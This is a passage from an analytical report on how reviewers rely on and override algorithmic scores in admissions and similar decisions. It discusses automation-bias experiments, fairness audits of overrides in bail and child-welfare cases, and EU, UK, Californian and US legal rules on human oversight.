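People can also miss errors when all the information they need is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a recommended mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the recommendation was too harsh. For the others, one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the recommendation was too lenient. The researchers also varied at random whether they attributed the recommendation to a colleague or an AI.

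When the recommendation was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the recommendation was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

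Labeling the recommendation as AI made less difference than the error in it. Even when the harsh mark supposedly came from a colleague, teachers' marks were on average almost half as far from the fair mark as the recommendation was. Goulas and colleagues think harshness made the AI seem competent, but they asked teachers about its competence only after the marking. The teachers also had little at stake, since no student's real grade depended on their marks.

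If admissions reviewers behave similarly, the mistakes they leave uncorrected will tend to be those that keep people out. Because of selective labels, a university is also least likely to discover those mistakes later.

### Following biased advice

Reviewers may be most easily swayed when applicants look equally good. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 528 people chose whom to interview, with advice from a simulated AI. According to HCAMag, participants picked three of five candidates in each of four rounds. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and activities signalled their race. The first round had no AI advice, and the others had advice with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias.

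People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. With moderately biased advice they followed the AI's preference, whichever group it favoured, and with severely biased advice they picked its preferred candidates about 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that people don't automatically filter out a model's bias. But the candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI seemed to have no downside, and the 90% figure probably wouldn't apply if the AI preferred a plainly weaker candidate. The finding is more relevant to applicants 100 and 104, whose predictions are almost the same.

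Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that in a European Commission experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed advice from a discriminatory AI as often as advice from a fair one. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an account of the same experiment, describes overseers who largely ignored the advice and followed their own preferences, such as a belief that people of some nationalities are more reliable. The equal rates could be mistaken for automation bias, because reviewers who copy all advice and reviewers who ignore all advice both treat good and bad advice the same way.

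### Agreement rates

How often reviewers agree with the model is the easiest thing to check, but it is misleading in selective admissions because both reject most applicants. With 1,000 applicants and 100 places, a reviewer who admitted 100 people at random would agree with the model on about 820 files. A reviewer who replaced 20 of the model's choices would change a fifth of the class but agree with the model on 96% of files, disagreeing only on the 20 people let in and the 20 left out.

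The same caution applies to RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. Only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk do reoffend, so the officials may well be too compliant, but the low disagreement rate doesn't prove it. In the running example, the same rate would mean 32 disagreements, enough to change who gets 16 of the 100 places.

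A useful check is to count how many of the model's 100 recommended applicants each reviewer admits. Someone who ignored the model and chose at random would admit about 10, and someone who copied it would admit all 100. A good reviewer working independently would fall in between, so the count can identify extreme cases but can't show why a reviewer agreed with the model. Comparing reviewers also helps if the university assigns files at random. If most reviewers override the model on 3% of files and one has overridden none in 500, the university should ask that reviewer why.

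### Time per file

Time records can show when a reviewer finished files too quickly to have read them. If a file takes about 15 minutes to read, a reviewer who finishes 30 in an hour is relying on something else, perhaps the score. Because some people read faster than others, the university should compare each reviewer's times on files with and without a visible score.

Reviewers who spend longer on a file do not necessarily make better decisions. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about 11 seconds more per CV with the 75%-accurate AI than with the 85%-accurate AI, but were about equally accurate. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a file open without reading it. Review times are therefore useful for deciding whose files to check more closely, but they make a poor target.

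### Seeded errors

A university can test directly whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting some. It should use old or invented applications, so that nobody's admission depends on the test. Reviewers should be able to find the errors in the file, such as a mark entered on the wrong scale. The monitors in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had no way to find the errors they missed. The test should include scores that are too low as well as too high, because the Greek teachers may have handled the two differently.

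A test of whether reviewers catch wrong scores also needs files with correct scores. A reviewer who questions 12 of 20 wrong scores and 2 of 20 correct ones is finding errors. A reviewer who questions 12 of each catches just as many errors, but is only suspicious of the model, since they question correct scores equally often.

Twenty files are too few to judge one reviewer. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. If ten reviewers catch 120 of 200 between them, the office's overall rate is known to within about 7 percentage points. The office can use that overall rate to decide whether it needs better training or a clearer display of the marks behind each score, but the individual rates are too imprecise to rank staff.

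### Ratings before and after the score

The most informative check compares what reviewers thought before they saw the score with what they decided afterwards. If both ratings are predictions of first-year grades, then

reliance = (final rating − first rating) ÷ (model's prediction − first rating)

A reliance of 0 means the reviewer ignored the model, and 1 means the reviewer adopted its prediction. If a reviewer first expects applicant 104 to average 3.4, the model predicts 3.0, and the reviewer settles on 3.3, reliance is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The measure is unstable when the first rating and the prediction are almost equal, so the university should leave those files out.

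Two reviewers can have the same average reliance of 0.5 but use the model very differently. One may move halfway to the model's prediction on every file, while the other adopts the prediction on half the files and ignores it on the rest. The second may be using the model better if the files where they ignore it contain relevant facts that the model lacks. The written reasons in the log can show whether those files contain such facts.

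Having reviewers rate a case before they see the score helps measure how much they rely on it, but may not do much to prevent that reliance. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI that was wrong about the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the wrong advice, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw the advice and could accept it or change it, only 43% were right. At the same step, 34% of the other group were right, a difference that could be due to chance.

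Recording a first opinion may also make people cling to it. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer's prediction. Participants seldom changed their predictions, perhaps because they knew the computer was right only 68% of the time.

If reviewers ignore the model, the university will want to know whether they distrust computers or just give little weight to any new information. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, designed an experiment that separates these explanations. In it, 372 Danish doctors chose diagnoses and treatments for described patients before and after seeing a new piece of information. The information was equally accurate for everyone, but some doctors saw it as an AI prediction and others as the result of a familiar urine test.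 A university could run a similar test on practice files by attributing the same prediction to either the model or an experienced colleague, then telling reviewers the true source afterwards.

### Checks without a first rating

Asking for two ratings on every file takes time. Hiding the score in a random sample of files and comparing the results takes less, and would also supply a group of files reviewed without the score, which the 2022 admissions experiment lacked. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends such a comparison, along with records of decision time, corrections and the severity of errors.

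Suppose reviewers' ratings correlate .50 with the model's scores when the scores are hidden. If the university hides the scores in 100 files and shows them in 900, it has a good chance of detecting heavy copying that raises the correlation to about .70, but it would probably miss a milder influence that raises it to .60.

A university that retrains its model each year could also repeat the two-score experiment by choosing at random between the old and new models' scores, if the two models are about equally accurate. Because admission is rare, the university would need far fewer applications than the original experiment did if it measured the effect on reviewers' ratings instead. If the models disagreed as often as the original two, 1,000 applications would include about 730 with different scores, or 365 in each group. That is almost enough to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in the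 ratings.

If the ratings don't change, the university still has to find out whether reviewers are right to ignore the score. It can check this against the first-year grades of admitted students, allowing for range restriction. If adding the scores to the ratings does not improve predictions of those grades, reviewers lose no accuracy by ignoring the scores, and the university could stop showing them. If it does, reviewers are ignoring useful information, and the university has a reason to switch to mechanical synthesis.

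## Checking who gains and who loses from overrides

Reviewers may use a model's scores sensibly overall and still override them more readily for some groups of applicants than for others. Supporters of overrides expect them to make selection fairer, because a reviewer can notice when a score misrepresents an applicant, such as one whose school offered few advanced courses. Opponents expect overrides to bring back the prejudice that a fixed rule would keep out.

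Both could be right about the same office. A fixed rule stops reviewers from treating similar applicants differently, but it applies any bias it has to everyone, as Franglen's program did with non-European names. Leaving race out of the data does not guarantee a fair rule. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examines a machine-learning model for New York City's courts, built without data on race. The model would recommend release before trial 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. That difference made up 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations. Whether overrides make selection fairer therefore depends partly on how the model treats each group without them.

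### Counting overrides by group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get in. The favourable override rate is the share reviewers admit out of the group's applicants the model would reject. The unfavourable override rate is the share who end up without a place out of those the model would admit. Later outcomes, such as first-year grades, show how the admitted students did.

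Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants belong to group A and 400 to group B, and the model would admit 10% of each. Reviewers make 20 favourable overrides, 15 for group A and 5 for group B, and each group loses 10 places to make room.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Model would admit | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Favourable overrides | 15 of 540 (2.8%) | 5 of 360 (1.4%) |
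| Unfavourable overrides | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Finally admitted | 65 (10.8%) | 35 (8.75%) |

The overrides moved a net five places from group B to group A. Group B's applicants were half as likely as group A's to gain from an override and one and a half times as likely to lose from one. The university could easily miss this, because reviewers still agreed with the model on 96% of files and overrides took the same number of places from each group.

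Reviewers may not have judged any of the 20 people who lost places. If the office makes room by dropping whoever the model ranked lowest, group B lost ten places because it had ten of the bottom 20 applicants on the model's list. The log should separate applicants whom a reviewer chose to reject from those who lost their place because an override admitted someone else.

The table also doesn't show what caused the gap. Group A has 60% of the applicants the model would reject, so if reviewers picked at random, it would get 12 of the 20 favourable overrides on average. It would get 15 or more about one year in eight. If the same split continued for three years, group A would have 45 of 60 favourable overrides, and random picking would give it that many or more only about 1% of the time.

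Even a lasting difference could arise without bias, because overrides go mostly to people near the cut-off. If 38 of the 51 applicants just below it belong to group A, reviewers who treated all 51 alike would give that group about 15 of the 20 overrides. The university should therefore compare applicants with similar scores.

Reviewers may also favour one group because they are pursuing another goal. Lee and colleagues describe research on sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores, which many people would approve of. If most rural applicants belong to group A, overrides that keep the promise to rural schools will also favour group A, so the university should count those overrides separately.

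Equal admission rates also don't prove that the model was fair. Suppose applicants from group B would have earned better grades on average than those from group A. An accurate ranking would then have admitted more than 10% of group B, and the overrides made an existing unfairness worse.

### What later grades can add

Grades can help show whether reviewers held one group to a higher standard. Suppose reviewers admit applicants from group A if they expect them to average at least 3.0, but require an expected 3.2 from group B. Among students who only just got in, those from group B should earn higher grades on average. Economists call this comparison an outcome test.

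The test can mislead if the university compares all students admitted through an override instead of only those who barely got in. Suppose reviewers require a 3.0 average from both groups. Each of the 15 students from group A averages 3.0, as do four of the five from group B, but the fifth averages 4.0. Group B's average is then 3.2, even though reviewers held both groups to the same standard.

The groups are also too small to compare reliably. With 15 students in one and 5 in the other, the margin of error on the difference between their average grades is about 0.6 points either way. With ten years of data, it would still be about 0.2 points.

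Because of selective labels, the university also never learns how the ten displaced applicants from group B would have done. Deciding override requests by lottery would allow a fair comparison within each group. But with five requests a year from group B, the university would need about 25 years to detect even a difference of half a standard deviation.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Courts and child-protection agencies decide far more cases, so researchers have been able to measure overrides by race there. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 and recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. A checklist, mostly about criminal history, determined the risk level, which a court officer told the judge by telephone. The judge decided within minutes and could override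 the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk".

The law recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, although judges had previously granted it in only 32%. Judges became more lenient, but more so for white defendants. If they had always followed the recommendations, 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants would have avoided money bail, a gap of 3.3 points. In practice, 36.7% of Black defendants and 46% of white defendants avoided it, a gap of 9.3 points. Judges must therefore have overridden at least 60% of the lenient recommendations for Black defendants and at least 51% of those for white defendants. Black defendants were also less likely to get lenient bail than white defendants with identical scores.

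Albright traces the difference largely to judges who saw more Black defendants and responded less to the recommendation, so it does not mean that each judge treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones. For each 10-point increase in the Black share of a judge's defendants, the recommendation raised lenient bail by 3.8 points less, about a quarter of its average effect. Albright suggests that following a recommendation may protect judges from blame less in some counties than in others.

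The same thing could happen in admissions if the office assigns files by region. Suppose one reviewer reads 400 files that the model would reject, 300 from group A and 100 from group B, and overrides 5% of each group, or 15 and 5 files. A second reviewer reads the remaining 240 files from group A and 260 from group B and overrides none. Neither reviewer treats the groups differently, but their combined decisions produce the gap in the example. Assigning files at random would remove this cause.

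The racial comparison deserves less weight than Albright's main finding, that recommendations change judges' decisions. The later version of the paper, Albright (2025), keeps that finding but omits the comparison. The court data also do not record what officers and judges discussed by phone, so they cannot show why a judge overrode a recommendation.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

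Overrides seem to have had the opposite effect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff who screen reports of child neglect there have used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses county records to give each child a risk score from 1 to 20. A screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate before running the tool. A supervisor then makes the final decision.

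*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares screeners' and supervisors' decisions about which children to investigate with a simulated policy of investigating every child with a high algorithmic score and nobody else. Under the simulated policy, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With screeners and supervisors deciding, the gap was 9 points.

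The county then pointed out errors in the data, such as children who each appeared under several identity numbers, and supplied a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated every calculation with the corrected data.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
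|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result held, but a comparison of accuracy reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for staff who used it. In the second, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate.

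The simulated policy would have investigated more children than the staff did, which alone could have widened the gap, but this probably does not explain the whole difference. If the county had investigated only the 26% of children whom the tool marked for investigation by default, the gap would still have been 11.7 points.

A bigger doubt is that staff may have avoided the tool's larger racial gap mostly by deciding cases as they did before they had it. The first row of the table shows that they investigated almost the same shares of Black and white children before they had the tool as after.

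Interviews suggest that some of the disagreement was deliberate. Screeners told Cheng and colleagues that they considered the whole report and adjusted for the tool's limitations. A 2022 post by GroupLens, a computing research lab at the University of Minnesota, describes a screener who checked a parent's criminal record only for signs of drug abuse. In this screener's view, a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A formula that counts old convictions will give higher scores to any group that has more of them, so ignoring irrelevant convictions could narrow the gap.

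De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff in the same county resisted wrongly computed scores, but this is weaker evidence that people can correct unfairness. If a formula works as designed but is biased, each score may look plausible, and people will see the bias only when they compare many families.

A smaller gap in investigation rates is not always fairer, because children in one group may face greater danger. It may then be right to investigate more of them, and an investigation can bring a family help as well as intrusion. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, therefore also estimated the gap between children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Before staff had the tool, they investigated Black children in this comparison at a rate 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points higher, close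 to the overall gap of 11 points in the data.

Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never intended to use the tool without people. They compared decisions on reports from 2010 to 2020, before and after the county introduced the tool, and found that it narrowed the overall gap by 3.3 points. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, where the tool made investigation the default. Mistakes in both directions became less common for both groups, judging by which children the authorities later removed from home. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool and so had a stake in the result, but their before-and-after comparison is more useful for judging whether to introduce the tool.

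An experiment elsewhere supports the same conclusion. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomized child-protection workers' access to a risk score and found that access narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. But only about 4% of the children in that system were Black, so the result may not apply to a place like Allegheny County, where more than half of reports involve a Black child.

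Reviewers may be fairer than a model and still become fairer when they use it. A university that compares its reviewers only with the model will miss any such improvement. It also needs to know whom they would admit without a score, which it can learn by having them rate applicants before they see one.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

In both Allegheny County and Kentucky, overrides changed more outcomes for Black people than for white people. In Allegheny County, they lowered the share of Black children investigated by 17.7 percentage points on balance, compared with 6.9 points for white children. In Kentucky, they lowered the share of Black defendants who avoided money bail by 54.8 points, compared with 48.8 points for white defendants. Most overrides in Allegheny County spared families an investigation, while most in Kentucky imposed money bail. A university should therefore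 count favourable and unfavourable overrides separately.

The decision process also differed. Kentucky judges had a few minutes on the telephone to decide. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how they used the scores and that they faced no penalty for ignoring them. In Allegheny County, screeners collected information and made their own recommendation before they saw the score, and supervisors made the final decision. Any of these differences could explain the results, but the studies did not vary them one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered most.

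Admissions reviewers are more like the screeners than the judges, because they usually have a full file and colleagues who can check their work. But reviewers have a fixed number of places, whereas judges, as Albright points out, can grant lenient bail to one more defendant without denying it to another.

Decisions can become fairer without becoming less accurate. Angelova and colleagues found that the 10% of bail judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also fairer.

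### A balanced shortlist and the people who choose from it

A university can also try to make selection fairer by changing the list that reviewers start from. In 2024, researchers published a test of the effect of removing race from a ranking model at the selective American university described earlier. According to Lee and colleagues, the top-ranked group became less diverse without becoming meaningfully stronger academically, and outcomes became more arbitrary for most applicants. The question has become pressing for American universities since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

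The finding is about the ranking, so it does not show how the admitted class would have changed. Officers at the same university seemed to pay little attention to which of two scores they saw, so they might have admitted much the same people from a less diverse list. In that case, the university would have had to rely on its officers to admit a diverse class despite the model's less diverse ranking.

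A balanced shortlist can also lead to unbalanced hiring. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, studied a rule that some technology firms use to hire more women. An algorithm puts equal numbers of men and women on a shortlist, and a manager chooses from it. They proved that the rule helps women less when the algorithm's criteria match the manager's more closely, even if the manager is unbiased.

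For example, suppose 70 men and 30 women of similar ability apply for four jobs. The algorithm shortlists the ten best men and the ten best women. If the manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does, the manager will hire the best four of the original 100, because all four are on the shortlist. The firm would have hired the same four without the rule, and on average 1.2 of them are women. If the manager's ranking is unrelated to the algorithm's, everyone on the shortlist is equally likely to be hired, and the firm hires two women on average.

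Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated how closely the two sets of criteria match, using almost 800,000 applications to eight American technology firms. The average correlation was .43. They then simulated the rule for jobs where most applicants were men.

| | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All these jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical jobs | 23% | 50% | 36% |

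The rule helped, but about half of its effect had disappeared by the finalist stage. The managers in the simulation had no bias, but someone who saw women's share fall from 50% to 41% might conclude that they were biased.

The same effect could explain the overrides in the example with groups A and B. If the model admits 10% of each group only because the university gave group B a lower cut-off, reviewers who share the model's criteria will find that applicants just below group A's cut-off are stronger than those just above group B's. Their overrides will favour group A, even if they have nothing against group B. If the university lowered the cut-off because group B's marks understate its members' ability, it must explain this to reviewers, or they may undo the correction.

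Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest shortlisting men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In their simulations, this produced the most diverse hires with little loss of quality. By contrast, matching women's share of the shortlist to their share of applicants reduced diversity, because the firms had been shortlisting women at a higher rate than men.

The simulations used models of managers, based on their past decisions, and partly invented figures for candidates' quality. Real managers may dislike a shortlist that doesn't suit their tastes, or think less of the women on it because they know about the rule. Still, the study adds to the case against training a model on past selection decisions. A balanced shortlist achieves least when the model's choices closely match the manager's, and a model trained to copy the manager makes that match as close as possible.

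### Like applicants, different reviewers

Two groups can have equal results even when similar individuals are treated differently. Suppose two applicants have nearly identical files, but one goes to a reviewer who requests many overrides and the other to a reviewer who requests none. If each reviewer treats groups A and B alike and reads the same mix of files, comparing the groups will not reveal the problem. Parasurama and Ipeirotis distinguish group fairness, which makes some average equal across groups, from individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people.

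Discretion makes individual fairness harder to achieve. A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society found "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed risk-based recommendations. But in Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less from one worker to another after the county adopted the tool.

A university can measure how consistent its reviewers are by having two of them independently read the same 100 files near the cut-off. If each requests 20 overrides at random, they will agree on about 4 applicants. If they agree on only 5, who gets an override depends mostly on who reads the file. If they agree on 15, they are probably responding to something in the files, though it could be a prejudice they have in common.

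A fixed rule avoids this inconsistency, but it can treat people alike when their situations differ. Suppose another applicant has the same marks and test result as applicant 104 but has not lost a parent. The formula gives both applicants the same score because the death is not one of its inputs. Applicant 104 can reasonably object that this is not equal treatment, and that the university should consider each applicant's circumstances.

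This is a strong reason to consider the bereavement, but a weaker reason to let a reviewer decide how much it should count. A reviewer who makes allowance for it is still generalising, because nobody knows how far this particular applicant will recover. Another bereaved applicant may get a less sympathetic or more hurried reviewer. Both applicants have the same claim to be judged in their own circumstances, but reviewers with discretion may honour that claim for only one of them.

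The university can often meet the claim with a rule. It could ask every applicant about serious disruptions and, where there is evidence, leave the affected term out of the average. For applicant 104, this would raise the figure for school marks from 1.30 to 1.50:

score = 0.6 × 1.50 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 1.22

That is enough to pass applicant 100, who has 1.12, and anyone with the same kind of evidence would get the same correction. Rules cannot cover every circumstance, so the university still needs a way to handle rare ones. A second reader can at least check that the office has treated similar earlier cases the same way.

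Banning overrides might not remove discretion. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the work. In admissions, it could move to the ratings that reviewers supply to the formula, so an audit that compares groups should cover those ratings too.

Unequal results can also arise before a reviewer opens any file, because some applicants' circumstances are less likely to be reported. Suppose a bereavement has kept 24 applicants from group A and 16 from group B just below the cut-off, 4% of each group. Staff at the schools most of group A attend have more time to write detailed letters, so the letters mention the bereavement for 15 of the 24 but only 5 of the 16. If reviewers override the prediction for every applicant whose bereavement they read about, they will make the 15 and 5 overrides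 in the example. A question about such circumstances on the application form would give the other 20 applicants the same chance to have their marks explained.

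## Meeting the law and answering applicants

If a school doesn't mention an applicant's bereavement, the applicant may have no chance to raise it before being rejected. The applicant may then ask whether a person made the decision and whether anyone can change it. Four laws on automated decisions partly answer both questions. They differ on whether a reviewer must be able to override the model, but none requires evidence that overriding helps.

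| Law | Must a reviewer be able to override the model? | Must the institution show that overriding helps? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception allows a fully automated decision | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Usually only after an applicant asks for a person to intervene | No |
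| California's privacy regulations | No, but a company whose reviewers can override avoids the rules on automated decisions | No |

### Data protection in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The article covers simple formulas as well as machine learning, so it could apply to a computer that adds up two marks and sends out rejections.

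An institution may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A national law would be the natural basis for a ranking like Denmark's grade-average quota. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting the contract exception apply even where a human could have made the decision.

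A university can also stay outside Article 22 by having people make the decisions. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token check. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the article to scores that one organization produces and another acts on. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a customer's score, and the bank refused the customer a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

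A university that buys its predictions from an outside company could face the same argument. If its reviewers rarely admit applicants with low scores, a court might treat the score as the decision, even though the reviewers were free to override it. The ruling sets no acceptable rate of agreement between reviewers and scores, and it does not depend on whether reviewers who depart from a score choose better. Reviewers who read every file and often override the score are therefore safer under Article 22 than those who rarely override it, even if their overrides are worse.

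### The AI Act and its new timetable

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it determines admission to education at any level, filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

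Reviewers must therefore be able to override the system, but they don't ever have to do so, and nobody has to test whether their overrides are any good. The Act does require developers to declare how accurate the system is, so a university will know how well the model predicts by itself, but not how accurate the predictions are after reviewers change them.

The Act may not apply to the formula in the running example at all. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and a committee could have chosen the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. The Act is more likely to cover a formula whose weights a computer learned from data on past students, though it is less clear whether it covers simple regressions.

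The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as admissions and recruitment, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management. A system that meets a published standard counts as complying with the matching part of the Act. Universities designing their oversight now can work from the wording of Article 14, but they have no agreed way to show that they comply.

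Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly gave EU lawmakers more time. The delay's one advantage for reviewers is that universities can use the extra admissions round to measure overrides before they must allow them.

### Britain and California

Britain has moved towards allowing automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 from February 2026. A decision now counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. To judge this, an institution must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

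A British university can now generally let a formula fill all 100 places without a reviewer. The university must tell applicants about the decision and let them put their case, contest the decision, and have a person intervene. Stricter limits apply if an automated decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Those limits could cover a rule that excludes a term's marks because the applicant was ill, but probably not one that excludes them because a parent died.

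California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Companies already using it for important decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover educational admissions and hiring, but only by for-profit companies above a certain size, so they do not apply to public or non-profit universities.

The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company avoids them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, applicants can usually opt out of the automated decision. A company can refuse an opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result. In admissions and hiring, it can also refuse if it uses the technology only to assess how well applicants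 would perform, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This last condition is the closest the rules come to requiring evidence, and it covers the model rather than the reviewer.

California has separate regulations on discrimination by automated hiring tools, in force since October 2025. They make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence in court and require employers to keep records for four years. They do not require that a person be able to override the tool.

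These laws can reward an institution for choosing less accurately. A Californian company could avoid the legal requirements for automated decisions by letting reviewers adjust its formula, if they really analysed each case. But in the experiment with ticket agents, people who could adjust a fixed rule predicted less accurately than the rule did.

### Whether oversight rules protect poor systems

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by letting agencies justify faulty or controversial systems on the grounds that somebody will catch the mistakes. When nobody does, the agency can blame the person assigned to oversee the system.

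Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

Experiments like the one in which monitors failed to correct a model's largest errors support the first part of this argument. The second part depends on what the institution would do without the model. If a university would otherwise rely on reviewers alone, who usually predict less well than a formula, then a rule that makes people willing to accept a decent formula could improve selection, even if the oversight itself achieves little. This reply does not apply to a bad system like Franglen's program, because a right to override it would only have given St George's another reason to keep it.

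Defenders of oversight can also say that it has purposes besides raising average accuracy. If a clerk mistypes a mark, someone needs the authority to correct the result, however rarely this happens. The AI Act also sets requirements for data, accuracy and record-keeping, so it does not rely on oversight alone.

These are good reasons to let somebody intervene, but they are not the evidence Green demands. Comparing reviewers' ratings with later grades is much quicker than running a lottery of override requests, which a university might say takes too long. A law could require large institutions to make this comparison without requiring proof that each override was right. For a small programme, a regulator could accept results pooled from several universities.

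### Race in American admissions

American law used to give universities that wanted to consider race a reason to prefer holistic judgement to a formula. In 2003, in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan undergraduate admissions system that automatically gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 of the 100 points needed to guarantee a place. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court upheld admissions at the university's law school, where reviewers weighed race as one factor among many in each file.

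The Court removed that reason in June 2023, when it ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina in cases brought by Students for Fair Admissions. A reviewer may no longer override a model to favour applicants of a particular race, and a designer may not add points for race to the formula. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if the university connects it to something about that individual, such as courage or determination. Chief Justice Roberts warned universities not to use essays to bring back the system the Court had just ruled unlawful.

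As a result, the reasons reviewers write down matter more. "Showed determination by setting up a tutoring group after being harassed at school" describes something the applicant did. A reviewer who writes "Would raise the number of Hispanic students" has recorded an unlawful override, even if the same applicant could have been admitted for the first reason.

Models also need checking, because a model trained on decisions from before the ruling may reproduce some of the preference shown by committees that could lawfully consider race, even if race is not among its inputs.

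A promise to rural schools carries less legal risk, but still some. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia high school's plan to reserve places for pupils from each local middle school, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But in July 2025 the Justice Department warned in guidance that targeting particular places, or asking applicants about obstacles they had overcome, could be unlawful if the real purpose was racial. A university should therefore record its reasons for the promise before it sees any applications.

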